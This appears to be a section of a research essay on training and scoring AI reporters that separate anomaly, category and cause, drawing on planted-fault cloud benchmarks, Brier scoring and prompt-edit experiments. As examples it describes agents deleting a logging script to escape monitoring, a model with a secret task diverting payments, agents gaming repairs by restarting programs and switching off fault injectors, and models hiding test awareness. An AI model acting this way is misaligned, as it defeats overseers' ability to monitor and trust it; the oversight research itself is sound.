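A form with separate entries helps only if the system filling it in can tell an anomaly, a category and a cause apart. Researchers have tested some of the methods needed to train and check this ability. They have planted faults in cloud software and scored AI agents on finding them, and they have trained models to predict what would change their own behaviour. The mathematics of scoring probabilities is also well established. The rest is still a proposal, since nobody has yet run the four-case test described below, scored three-entry reports in this way or trained a model to lower its over-claim rate.

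### Planted faults

Testers who plant a fault know the answers in advance, so they can mark a report about it. They also need cases in which the claims come apart. Otherwise a reporter could score well by assuming that everything unusual is tampering and all tampering is deliberate. For the coding agent, the cases might be:

| Case | What the testers plant | Unusual? | Category | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
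| Anomaly with no known category | A faulty file index makes the agent open the logging script hundreds of times without editing it | Yes | Unknown | Faulty index |
| Known category without anomaly | A tight time limit in every run, including the reference runs, often leads the agent to delete the script | No | Tampering | Time limit |
| Same category, different causes | One run has a secret instruction to escape monitoring, and another has a false note calling the script leftover code | Yes, in both | Tampering, in both | Secret instruction in one, false note in the other |
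| Same cause, different behaviour | A tight time limit in two runs only leads the agent to delete the script in one and skip half the tests in the other | Yes, in both | Tampering in one, incomplete work in the other | Time limit, in both |

Planting a factor doesn't guarantee that it causes anything, so the testers should also remove the time limit and check that the deletions become rarer. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a comparable check on cloud software. They ran 800 planned faults in a live system and rejected 46 that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. They kept a case only if the agent could observe every fact needed for the diagnosis. This makes the marking fair, but it means that "unknown" is never the right answer. A test of the three entries would need some cases with the decisive evidence removed and some runs with no fault.

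For cases where the category is the same but the causes differ, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake. A good forensic report should incriminate only the deliberate one. The post describes a rough version in which a model has to pay back a friend whose email address contains "thompson". The deliberate model also has a secret task of sending money to an address containing "thompsom". For the mistaken model, the researchers had a model do the honest task, then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom", so that both records show money going to the wrong address.

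An investigator might pass this test by searching for the correct spelling, which no longer appears in the mistaken model's record. A harder pair would give both models both spellings, so the investigator would have to find out whether each model had detected the difference.

The models that Sheshadri and colleagues built could be used in a related test, since some of them share a hidden behaviour but learned it in different ways. The investigating agent would have to report both the behaviour and how the model learned it.

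### Results from planted outages

Cloud computing has the most developed tests of this kind. *AIOpsLab* (2025) tests AI agents on failures in cloud systems and scores detection, localisation, root cause analysis and repair as separate problems. The eight agents on Microsoft's *Leaderboard* had average success rates of 73% for detection, 41% for localisation, and 31% for both root cause analysis and repair.

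The drop is large, but the leaderboard is undated and mostly covers old models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Its percentages also suggest only one or two dozen problems per stage. Detection requires only a yes or no, which an agent can guess. The agent with the highest average did not follow the pattern, scoring 60% on localisation and 83% on diagnosis.

In a newer and larger study, Wang and colleagues gave eleven models 754 cases from two simulated businesses, an online shop and a train ticket service. The models had to choose the faulty component and the type of fault from lists. In the shop, they named the right component in 75% of cases on average, the right type in 61% and both in 59%. For the ticket service, the averages were 59%, 54% and 49%. In the shop, all eleven models were better at naming the component than the type of fault. Some were better at naming the type on the ticket service,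 where one broken database can produce errors in several other components.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, object to splitting a failure into isolated problems, because in practice what an engineer learns at one step shapes the next. In their test, the agent works on a live system from start to finish, submitting a diagnosis and then attempting a repair. They still score the two separately. They also ran each of their 90 problems with "noise", meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a network delay. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stratus is an agent designed for repairing cloud systems. Each cell gives the success rate without noise and then with it:

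| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse. Clark and colleagues found that the agents always treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. Some then found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to that anomaly. These agents had correctly detected an anomaly but misdiagnosed the cause of the failure. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports the same tendency in an agent on OpenRCA, another outage benchmark.

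A successful repair is weaker evidence for a diagnosis than it seems. When the diagnosis was wrong, the agents still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time. The published rates for Claude Code without noise imply that about one in five of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent had corrected itself before the repair, but often it applied a familiar remedy for the symptom without understanding the cause. Clark and colleagues point out that agents could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

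Other benchmarks give a single figure. In OpenRCA, a model must identify the component, the reason and the time the fault began. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* explains that an answer earns a point only if every element is right, and lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. A score of about 34% could come from a model that gets each of the three elements right 70% of the time, independently, or from one that is nearly perfect on two and poor on the third. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led its version of ITBench with 47%. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so these scores are probably out of date, and the gaps between stages may have changed too.

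### A score for each entry

A combined score can hide a wrong diagnosis. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files. A model correctly identified file upload as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic. The answer still scored high on two automatic measures that count words shared with the reference answer. Many such answers have the form "A due to B", and this one correctly stated A, the affected function.

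One remedy is to have the reporter give a probability for each entry and to score each with a proper scoring rule, under which stating your true probability is the best policy. The Brier score is a common one. If the reporter gives a claim probability p, the loss is (1 − p)² when the claim is true and p² when it is false. A reporter who really believes the claim with probability q expects a loss of:

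q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the expected loss is smallest when p = q. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost something.

Suppose the testers planted a time limit, so the agent deleted the logging script to cut delay. The deletion was unusual and counted as tampering under the company's policy. Two reports each give a 95% probability that the deletion was unusual and an 85% probability that it was tampering. The cautious report divides the probability among causes as in the earlier form: 55% to cut delay, 25% leftover code, 10% to escape monitoring and 10% something else. The confident report gives 90% to escaping monitoring and 10% to cutting delay. The loss for the cause is half the sum of the squared errors over the four options, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The last column shows a reporter who knows nothing and divides the probability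 equally.

| Entry | Confident report | Cautious report | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Category | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.25 |
| Cause | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.375 |

Counting correct entries would give the confident report two out of three, but scoring each entry separately shows that its cause entry is more than twice as bad as knowing nothing. In training, the three losses can be added together because each depends on only one entry. Perfecting the anomaly entry would reduce the confident report's loss by at most 0.0025, so nearly all the possible improvement is in the cause entry. An overseer comparing reporters should keep the three averages separate, because the confident report's overall average loss is 0.28, lower than the 0.29 of a reporter who knows nothing.

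Using a pass mark as the training reward would weaken the incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose a reporter is 60% sure of a claim and passes only with a loss below 0.1. If it honestly reports 60%, its loss is 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false, so it always fails. It could pass whenever the claim is true by reporting 90% instead. Pass marks are safer for deciding whether to deploy a reporter that has finished training.

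### Over-claiming and needless "unknown"

A proper score depends on whether a claim turns out to be true, so a lucky guess can score well. The over-claim rate is the share of reports that assert a category or cause that the evidence given does not support. It penalizes unsupported guesses even when they are correct. A reporter that always wrote "unknown" would have an over-claim rate of 0%, so evaluators also need to measure the share of reports that say "unknown" when the evidence does support an answer.

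One way to combine them is to charge 4 for an over-claim and 1 for a needless "unknown". A reporter who is 80% sure that the evidence supports a cause then expects to pay 0.8 either way, which matches the form's 80% threshold. Suppose a test has 200 cases, and the evidence supports a cause in 120 of them:

| Reporter | Over-claims | Needless "unknown" | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names a cause | 80 (40%) | 0 | 320 |
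| Always writes "unknown" | 0 | 120 (60%) | 120 |
| Usually tells the cases apart | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 50 |

Somebody has to decide what the evidence supports. For each planted fault, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, with alternatives where more than one set of facts would do. In one case, a service was set to pass requests only to programs with a "production" label, but the programs lacked that label. An agent that read the service's settings but didn't check the programs' labels could name the fault correctly without having confirmed it.

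GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of the shop cases, but its evidence was incomplete in nearly half of those (33.1% of all cases). Only about 35% of cases ended in a diagnosis that was both correct and fully supported, which implies an over-claim rate of roughly 65%. That rate is slightly too high because the lists of facts were incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 100 correct but unsupported diagnoses from three models by hand, they found that 5% rested on valid evidence missing from the lists. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source, and in 22% it had guessed from ambiguous evidence.

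The scoring counted a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so GPT-5 could not improve its score by withholding an answer. A model scored with the penalties above might behave differently, but nobody has tested this.

Changing the agent program that runs a model can reduce some over-claiming without any training. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several agent programs that organise its work differently. On the ticket service, replacing a simple loop with Codex raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%, but increased the amount of text processed by about 60%.

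Reviewers can also record unsupported causes as a separate type of error. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) classifies reasoning failures in root cause analysis. One category is "spurious causal attribution", a causal claim that neither the alerts nor the known structure of the system supports. Another is inferring a cause that came after its effect.

### Training on the results of experiments

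The best evidence that a model can learn to make better causal claims comes from the other half of CHIVE, the project that edited prompts and measured whether a behaviour changed. Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the edit would change a certain behaviour. The measured result was the correct answer.

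They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368, split evenly between yes and no answers. Claude Opus had run the experiments on the smaller model, so that model might have learned partly from Opus's choice of what to test. The larger model ran the experiments on itself, so Opus's choices are less likely to explain its improvement.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and added an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had answered in line with the hint and now had to say whether removing it would have changed the answer. Each cell in the table gives how often the model said yes when the hint had mattered, followed by how often it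 said yes when the hint had not. The table includes Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations, for comparison.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinions | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

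Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered that the hint had mattered, and the larger one almost never did. Training improved both, but the smaller model still answered yes too often on exam cues, and the larger one still answered yes too rarely. The larger model ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so asking it for probabilities would probably recover some of what it had learned.

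The models also improved on new experiments of the original kind, including some on conversations from a different source. There they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. These gains generalized much further than those from earlier training of this sort, which had mostly transferred from one style of hint to another.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improvement from training doesn't seem to come from introspection. This may help oversight, because a company could train a separate monitor to make these predictions without relying on the model under suspicion.

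Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. Here the model learned to write a structured report listing the observed behaviour, the causes that experiments supported, the causes they refuted and the evidence for each. This is the closest anyone has come to training a model on a separated report, although it has no entry for anomalies. The structured format was not consistently better than a plain paragraph. On the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at identifying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model didn't improve.

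### How the training could fail

The smaller model's reports show that a model can learn the form of an explanation without learning to make it accurate. After training on explanations, it blamed the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the trained models' explanations of other behaviours to a range of models and had them predict the results of prompt edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong. A model trained on the three-entry form might likewise learn to fill in plausible alternatives and percentages. Scoring the percentages against planted causes would reveal this, but checking that every entry is complete would not.

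Planted faults can also differ from natural ones in how often each cause occurs. Suppose that half of the planted tampering is deliberate, and that a model learns to recognise evidence that is four times as likely if the tampering was deliberate as if it was a mistake. In the test, the model will correctly report an 80% chance of intent when it finds this evidence. If only 1% of real tampering is deliberate, the same evidence supports a probability of about 4%. The model would need to use the real base rate, or an overseer would have to adjust the model's estimates.

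The faults may be unrepresentative too. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired faults 28% of the time on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks had left out, compared with 61% on problems taken from those benchmarks. One new problem simulated a failing disk. In three runs each, Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results also depended on how hidden behaviours were planted. Their best tool identified the behaviours in more than 80% of runs when the models had learned them from documents, but it gave much smaller gains on models trained on example conversations. Testers who plant faults by only one method may therefore train a reporter to recognise that method.

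According to Clark and colleagues, agents in AIOpsLab and ITBench could find and switch off the programs that injected the faults. Clark and colleagues' own benchmark hides these programs.

Free-text explanations need a judge, and judges can favor explanations that sound confident. Karvonen and colleagues tried using a language model to grade explanations directly and found it unreliable, because an explanation often named something close to the true cause without matching it. Longer explanations with more guesses also had more chances to mention the right cause.

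A checklist reduces this problem. Clark and colleagues' judge answers nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, three each on where the fault began, what exactly went wrong and how far it spread. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass, so three noes on any one subject fail it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Two other models tried as judges agreed with the expert on 85 and 88. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the agents under test.

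The hardest cases are those in which nobody can plant or check the cause. An overseer might want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues point out that experiments that change only the suspected cause are often difficult to design, and telling a model that it is not being tested may itself make the model suspicious. Without a known answer, nobody can score the cause entry or train on it. The only guide to how far to trust the reporter is then its record on planted causes, which may not carry over to a model that is trying to hide its reasons.
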